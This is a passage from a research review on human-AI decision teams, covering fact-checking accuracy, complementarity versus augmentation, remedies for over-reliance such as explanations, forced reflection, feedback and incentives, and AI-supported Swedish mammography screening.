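Even a gain of 0.4 points may be optimistic. The people in the experiment could look things up and GPT-4o couldn't, but Sol has already searched the web. If its answer is still uncertain after that, a person who runs a similar search may find the same inconclusive pages. In Kong and colleagues' terms, web search probably increases the overlap between the AI's evidence and the person's, and the estimate doesn't account for this.

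On the other hand, Sol tended to give round numbers when asked for a probability. More precise estimates might make it easier to pick out the statements where people could help.

Some of Sol's apparent mistakes are errors in the answer key. The researchers checked 20 of them and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 cases and Sol was clearly mistaken in 8. If that share holds for the rest, about 5% of Sol's answers are real mistakes, which leaves people even less to correct.

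The estimate can't be applied to every kind of work, because checking short factual statements against Wikipedia suits an AI with web search unusually well. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) argue that AI has overtaken experts fastest on narrow, clearly specified tasks with results that are easy to score. They consider human strengths more lasting in long projects, unfamiliar problems, physical work and knowing when one is wrong, though they note that these advantages have also been shrinking.

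Experiments on human-AI teams need tasks with answers that are easy to score, so complementarity may be disappearing from experiments sooner than from ordinary work. Xu and colleagues, for example, left out 300 factual questions because the AI got nearly all of them right.

### Is complementarity the right standard?

Ferrario and colleagues point out that complementarity is impossible with an AI that makes no mistakes, because no team can do better than that AI alone. A person who always followed it would also make no mistakes, so a team can be reliable without achieving complementarity.

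The choice of standard also depends on which options are available. Vaccaro and colleagues compare teams with their better member because people could use that member alone. If the law requires a doctor or judge to make the decision, nobody can use the AI alone, so the practical question is whether the person decides better with the AI than without it (augmentation). By that standard, the fact-checkers should have used GPT-4o in every case, since it raised their accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%.

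Comparing the team with the AI is still useful in such cases because it shows how much the requirement reduces accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues allow that society may prefer people to make the final decision, and their results can be used to estimate how much accuracy is lost by following that preference. In the second stage of their experiment, accuracy was 2.6 percentage points lower when people made every decision than with selective automation. With Sol, the estimated loss is 3.7 points, or 37 more mistakes per 1,000 statements.

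That may be worth accepting, because accuracy leaves out much of what people want from an important decision. Ferrario and colleagues list fairness, legal compliance and accountability among the things it doesn't measure. For example, a team could be more accurate overall than either of its members but make more mistakes about one group of patients, and the overall score wouldn't show this.

They also want researchers to count what a gain costs. They propose a net gain:

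net gain = reduction in error compared with the better member − *k* × cost of working together

Here *k* is the smallest improvement an institution would accept for each unit of cost. Suppose a hospital wants to avoid at least one error for every 100 minutes of additional work. A team that avoids two errors is worthwhile if it needs 150 more minutes, but not if it needs 300. Hospitals, courts and schools could reasonably choose different values of *k*, so a claim that complementarity is worth the effort means little without the value used.

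Ferrario and colleagues give the example of an imaginary forensic laboratory, where an examiner and a voice-recognition tool compare recordings of robbery calls with interviews of suspects. The two usually agree, and working together makes them only slightly more accurate. But the examiner has to document every additional comparison well enough to defend it in court, which delays other cases. The laboratory may do better to focus on checking its methods and recognising recordings that are too poor to use.

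Some decisions, or parts of decisions, have no agreed answer against which to score the human or the AI, so complementarity can't be the standard for them. Xu and colleagues argue that judging whether an AI's behaviour matches human intentions requires human input, especially in new situations where the AI can't reliably tell what people want. Many decisions involve both values and facts. A judge deciding on bail has to weigh public safety against a defendant's freedom, which is a question of values, but how likely the defendant is to miss a court date is a factual question on which an AI might do better.

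The strongest argument against giving up the comparison is that requiring a human decision may not provide an independent check. Shi and colleagues found that people with AI assistance corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes, so a person can sign off on a decision they have barely checked. People affected by the decision would then be worse off whenever that person rejected good advice, and would get little protection in return. Margondai and colleagues argue for redesigning the human role instead of defending it, so that people concentrate on specifying the work, verifying it and overseeing the system. They acknowledge that this shift is so far barely visible in data on real jobs.

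Ferrario and colleagues advise regulators to require monitoring, incident reports and new tests after each update, rather than make complementarity a legal requirement. This seems right, since a hospital shouldn't fail an inspection because its AI has become too accurate for its doctors to improve on. But regulators could still require institutions to publish how the person, the AI and the team each perform, so that the public can see how much performance is lost by having a person decide and whether to keep accepting that loss.

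## Which remedies reduce these failures, and by how much?

When a person has to make the final decision, designers have tried to improve it with explanations, enforced pauses, warnings, training and bonuses. A good remedy makes people follow wrong advice less often without making them reject right advice much more often. It also mustn't take so much time or annoy people so much that they stop using it.

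How much rejected right advice is acceptable depends on how often the AI errs. Let *e* be the share of advice that is wrong. Let *g* be the percentage points a remedy adds to people's accuracy when the advice is wrong, and *l* the points it costs them when the advice is right. Then:

change in accuracy = *e* × *g* − (1 − *e*) × *l*

The remedy raises overall accuracy only if the AI's error rate, *e*, is greater than *l* ÷ (*g* + *l*), where *g* is the accuracy gained when the AI is wrong and *l* is the accuracy lost when it is right. If a remedy adds 10 points when the AI is wrong and subtracts 5 when it is right, the AI must be wrong more than a third of the time for the remedy to help. With an AI that errs 10% of the time, the same remedy lowers overall accuracy by 3.5 points. Several of the experiments below used an AI that was wrong in a fifth or a quarter of cases, so a remedy that broke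 even there could lower accuracy with a better AI.

### Explanations

Explanations are supposed to let people judge whether the AI has good reasons for its answer. Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), the experiment with fixed advice that Riedl and Weidmann later reanalysed. About 100 people in each group judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school entrance exam. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words that supported the answer.

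On the beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone and the AI was 84% accurate. People working with the AI reached 89% without explanations and 88% with them. These averages are similar, but on both the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could see those mistakes without help.

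The researchers also tried giving arguments for both possible answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but they did not become significantly more accurate overall, since they could doubt its answer without knowing which answer was right. Even so, on the logic questions, 63% of people who saw expert-written arguments of this kind found the AI useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence.

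*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they gain from it. If so, explanations should help only when they make checking much easier. In the experiments, people looked for the one true exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path, which ran through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

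Among 340 people, showing the path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance in the largest ones. Written directions ("left, up, right") did not help even in the largest mazes, presumably because they were also hard work to follow. The 15 people who saw the path turn blue where it crossed a wall never accepted a wrong answer.

These explanations exposed every mistake by design. But an LLM can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, and Sun (2026) warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that an explanation can be persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its answer.

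Tests with LLMs support both findings. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large preregistered experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the response cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Readers can spot a contradiction without solving the whole problem. Shi and colleagues showed people candidate answers with rationales that offered no such clue, and these people caught fewer of the model's mistakes.

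In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026), non-experts judged factual claims with an AI's help and could open the evidence behind its verdict. They relied on that evidence regardless of the type of explanation they saw or how certain the AI was. They used it less often when they had a written explanation, but went back to it when the explanation seemed flawed or incomplete. They also tried to guess how reliable the sources were, even though the researchers had removed the sources' names.

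People can misread evidence, so it isn't a complete safeguard. The dermatology physicians who thought a source supported CORA's wrong answer usually abandoned their own correct answer. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reviews earlier research and concludes that explanations reduce over-reliance only when people are made to engage with them, gain something by doing so, or find doing so easier than the task itself.

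### Making people think before they see the answer

Another approach is to delay the advice so that people have to think for themselves. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways of doing this. People had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first. The 199 participants looked at photos of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. The simulated AI identified that ingredient 75% of the time.

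| | No AI | AI advice shown at once | AI advice after forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Forced reflection recovered less than half of the accuracy that people lost to wrong advice. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people must have benefited less from right advice. The averages in the table imply that their accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%. By the formula above, forced reflection would leave overall accuracy unchanged with an AI that was wrong about a fifth of the time, and would lower it with a more accurate AI.

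People rated the systems that forced them to reflect as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also liked and trusted them slightly less, though those differences could be due to chance. People who liked or trusted their system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a company that chose its interface by user ratings could end up with the one whose users do worst in those cases.

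Professionals can easily adopt the rule of deciding before they see the AI's assessment. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this rule with 19 veterinary radiologists, who each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessment from the start, and eight saw it only after recording their own. The AI was 94% accurate.

The radiologists who decided first agreed with the AI on 89% of findings, compared with 91% for those who saw the AI's output immediately. Those who decided first revised only 70 of 10,560 assessments. They were 90% accurate, compared with 91% for the other group, a difference too small for this study to distinguish from chance.

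On the findings where experts were most likely to agree about the right answer, deciding first was associated with higher accuracy when the AI was wrong (66% versus 62%) and lower accuracy when it was right (94% versus 96%). Both estimates are imprecise. If the differences are real, deciding first improves overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong in more than a third of cases, and this AI was wrong far less often.

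Deciding first took no more time, as both groups averaged just over three minutes per X-ray. But those who decided first found the AI useful for 17% of the X-rays, compared with 36% in the other group, and felt it sped them up less. People who have already made a diagnosis may see little reason to reconsider it.

Order had almost no effect on how often radiologists reported critical findings. When the AI flagged one, they reported it 67% of the time if they saw the AI's output first and 65% if they decided first. For less serious findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. The radiologists may have looked more carefully for anything life-threatening, whatever the AI suggested.

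Similarly, in Everett and colleagues' trial of an LLM, clinicians averaged slightly higher scores when the AI gave its opinion first. A hospital may still want to keep the rule so that it has an independent human opinion on record, but it shouldn't expect the rule to make decisions more accurate if the AI is better than its doctors.

### Telling people when the model is unsure

LLMs often state answers without expressing doubt, and readers take plain statements as confident ones. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) therefore recommends training models to express uncertainty accurately, in words such as "I'm not sure, maybe" or as a score. Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues found support for this in experiments with reworded explanations.

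General warnings have done less well. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes an experiment in which 400 people answered logic questions or estimated numbers from images with an LLM's help. The researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of the words where the model's uncertainty was high, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the tasks, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance. In some groups, people became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the advice.

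A permanent disclaimer doesn't show which answers are wrong, so people can respond only by trusting all of them less. The reliability ratings that helped doctors with ChatGPT-5.1's advice differed from answer to answer. Because they came from other LLMs, they also added evidence that the original model didn't have. For both reasons, such ratings are probably a better example for future tools to follow than a standard warning.

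### Showing what each part of the evidence suggests

Many AI systems now combine several types of input, such as photos and text, into one answer. A person who could see what each one suggested might notice when the inputs conflict and look more closely. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the November 2026 experiment from the first section, tested this with 240 people who judged whether used cars were overpriced.

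GPT-5.1 assessed each car once from the photos, once from the specifications, and once from both together. All participants saw the combined verdict, and half also saw the two separate ones. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time, whether or not the separate verdicts agreed. Agreement between the separate verdicts was therefore no reason to trust the combined verdict more.

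| | Combined verdict only | Separate verdicts shown too |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice, all cars | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| Overrode wrong advice, all cars | 41.9% | 35.8% |
| Followed right advice, verdicts agreed | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Overrode wrong advice, verdicts agreed | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Followed right advice, verdicts conflicted | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Overrode wrong advice, verdicts conflicted | 46.2% | 46.7% |

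People treated agreement among the verdicts as confirmation and ignored disagreement. All the verdicts came from the same model, which could make the same mistake each time, so counting them as independent opinions would be correlation neglect. But the experiment doesn't establish why agreement was so persuasive.

Overall accuracy rose by 2.2 points, which could be due to chance. Any gain came from people following a fairly accurate AI more often. By the formula, the same changes would lower accuracy if more than about 45% of the AI's advice were wrong. Even people who saw both the separate verdicts and written explanations were right only 66.9% of the time, less often than if they had accepted every combined verdict.

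The idea may work better in real systems, where conflict between inputs often does predict errors. The participants never learned the right answers, so they couldn't have discovered such a pattern anyway. The researchers suggest a version, not yet tested, that shows the separate verdicts only when they conflict and tells people what the conflict implies about reliability.

### Feedback and training

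People can learn when to trust an AI only if they find out when it was right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) report that only 10 of the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis included groups that found out the right answer during the main task. The typical experiment had a single session of 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback.

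The table shows how teams in each kind of experiment did against their better member. A positive *g* means that the team did better.

| Type of experiment | Results | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

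The estimated difference between experiments with and without feedback was 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69) overall and 0.60 (0 to 0.94) among experiments that included explanations. Berger and colleagues suggest that feedback teaches people which explanations to believe. That would help explain why explanations alone so often made people follow wrong advice.

The design supports only a weak claim about feedback. None of the 74 papers reported an experiment that randomly varied feedback, so the experiments that provided it may have differed from the rest in other ways. More than a third of the 98 results with feedback come from Bansal and colleagues, who deliberately chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Complementarity is easier to achieve under that condition than when the AI is much stronger.

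The effect stayed in the same direction when Berger and colleagues accounted for the meta-analysis's other factors one at a time, but they still describe their results as correlational. They called human learning "crucial" in the title of a December 2025 version of the paper, but the newer wording fits the evidence better.

Most of the experiments with feedback reported only average performance, which could hide improvement from the early cases to the later ones. Berger and colleagues reanalysed three datasets that recorded every answer and found that people learned to side with a better-performing AI over time only when they had useful signals to learn from.

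Feedback doesn't always help. Programmers improved with it in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, but fact-checkers in Agarwal and colleagues' study stayed overconfident even though they received it after every statement. Training without feedback on specific cases seems even less effective, since the physicians in Pakistan were still misled by faulty advice after taking a course on AI.

Feedback is also hardest to provide where mistakes matter most. A radiologist may wait years to learn whether a patient had cancer, and may never find out about patients who went elsewhere. Hospitals could instead have doctors practise on past cases with known outcomes, though the doctors would need time set aside for this.

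### Paying people to check

In another of Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments, 114 people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent. The highlighted path had a larger estimated effect than the higher pay (2.47 against 0.93 on the study's statistical scale), so making suggestions easier to check may work better than paying people to do a difficult check. However, small payments only partly protected people in the film experiments, and a bonus made no measurable difference to the radiologists' accuracy.

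Paying people for accuracy also becomes less effective as AI improves. If an AI errs once in 100 tasks, someone who copies every answer is right 99% of the time, and careful checking can add at most one percentage point. Yin, Su and Li (2026) worked out what this means for pay in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*.

In the simplest version of their model, a worker chooses an effort level *x* between 0 and 1. The worker catches an AI error with probability *x*, at a personal cost of *x*²/2. If the AI's error rate is *e* and each right answer earns *R*, each unit of effort adds *R* × *e* to expected pay, so the worker's best choice is *x* = *R* × *e*. To get an effort of 0.5, the employer has to pay 5 per right answer when the AI errs on 10% of tasks, and 50 when it errs on 1%.

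Yin and colleagues prove that no payment scheme based only on accuracy avoids this problem. Even with random spot checks or bonuses for high overall scores, the pay needed to maintain any given level of effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

They propose planting test cases in which the AI's answer is deliberately wrong and the employer knows the right one. Workers earn a bonus *b* for each planted mistake they correct. If a share *s* of tasks are planted, the worker's best level of effort is *s* × *b*, which doesn't depend on the AI's accuracy. With 5% of tasks planted and a bonus of 10, the worker again chooses an effort of 0.5. The worker then catches half of the planted mistakes, so the average bonus is only 0.25 per task. The employer also has to pay for creating the test cases.

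In simulations with survey and protein data, the method cut the cost of equally precise results by 70% to 80%. However, no people took part in the research, and the simulated workers responded to pay exactly as assumed in the model. Real workers might learn to recognise planted mistakes and check little else. A hospital also couldn't leave a false answer in a current patient's record, so it would have to use old cases or correct the answer before anyone acted on it.

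Planted cases could also give workers the prompt feedback that most jobs lack, if employers tell them which mistakes they missed. The model doesn't include this benefit.

### Dividing the work in Swedish breast screening

The largest success so far came from using AI to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every one. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this procedure or to one supported by AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

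Unlike selective automation, this arrangement left no case to the AI alone. It saved time by deciding where a second radiologist was most needed.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* in January 2026. The table also includes detection rates and reading time from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years.

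| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologists' reading workload | 44% lower | – |

Screening with AI support found more cancers with far less reading and no more false alarms, but its effect on interval cancers is less certain. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer interval cancers with AI support (82 compared with 93), with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. This narrowly met the trial's goal of showing that AI support was no more than 20% worse.

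Screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have come to light before the next screening. Finding them sooner could allow gentler treatment or save lives, but some might never have caused harm. There were also fewer large and aggressive interval cancers with AI support, which is encouraging, but the researchers report those counts only descriptively.

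MASAI compared AI-supported radiologists with pairs of radiologists, so it doesn't show whether the AI-supported radiologists would have beaten the AI alone. It also can't separate the benefit of having the AI assign second readers from the benefit of having it mark suspicious areas. The ScreenTrustCAD study, which *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* also covers, comes closer to testing complementarity. Compared with two radiologists, one radiologist with AI found 1.04 times as many cancers (1.00 to 1.09), and the AI alone found 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04).

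The division of work depends on the accuracy of the software's scores. In the study that compared versions of the software, the version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. But both gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers. Under the MASAI rule, more than half of these cancers, which are the most likely to be missed, would have had only one reader.

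### The remedies side by side

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Size of effect | Side effects and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Over-reliance and under-reliance | 88% accurate with them and 89% without on beer reviews | People may follow more wrong advice, yet find the AI more useful |
| Explanations that make errors easy to see | Over-reliance | Less over-reliance in the hardest mazes, and none with the clearest version | Little benefit on easier tasks; the error has to be visible |
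| Forced reflection | Over-reliance | People followed wrong advice 48% of the time instead of 64% | No gain in overall accuracy; the system seems more complex |
| Deciding before seeing the advice | Over-reliance | Agreement with the AI fell from 91% to 89% | People also agree less with right advice and find the AI less useful; no extra time |
| Disclaimers and highlighted uncertainty | Over-reliance | Less over-reliance in some versions of the tasks | Generally no better appropriate reliance; some misplaced confidence |
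| Reliability ratings for each answer | Over-reliance | Doctors scored 7.6 points higher | Doctors may follow the ratings uncritically |
| Separate verdicts for each type of input | Over-reliance and under-reliance | People followed right advice 74.7% of the time instead of 69.8% | They overrode wrong advice 35.8% of the time instead of 41.9% |
| Feedback on the right answer | Over-reliance and under-reliance | Teams did 0.34 standard deviations better, but only as a correlation | Requires prompt and reliable answers |
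| Higher pay for accuracy | Skipped checks | Less over-reliance in mazes; no measurable effect on radiologists' accuracy | Costs more as the AI improves |
| Planted test cases | Skipped checks | Not tested on people | Requires known answers and deliberate mistakes |
| Selective automation | Over-reliance and under-reliance | 74.9% accurate, against 72.3% when people decided everything | Adds less to a more accurate AI |
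| AI decides which mammograms need a second reader | Missed cancers and integration cost | Screening caught 80.5% of cancers instead of 73.8%, with 44% less reading | No clear fall in interval cancers; some additional cancers may be harmless |
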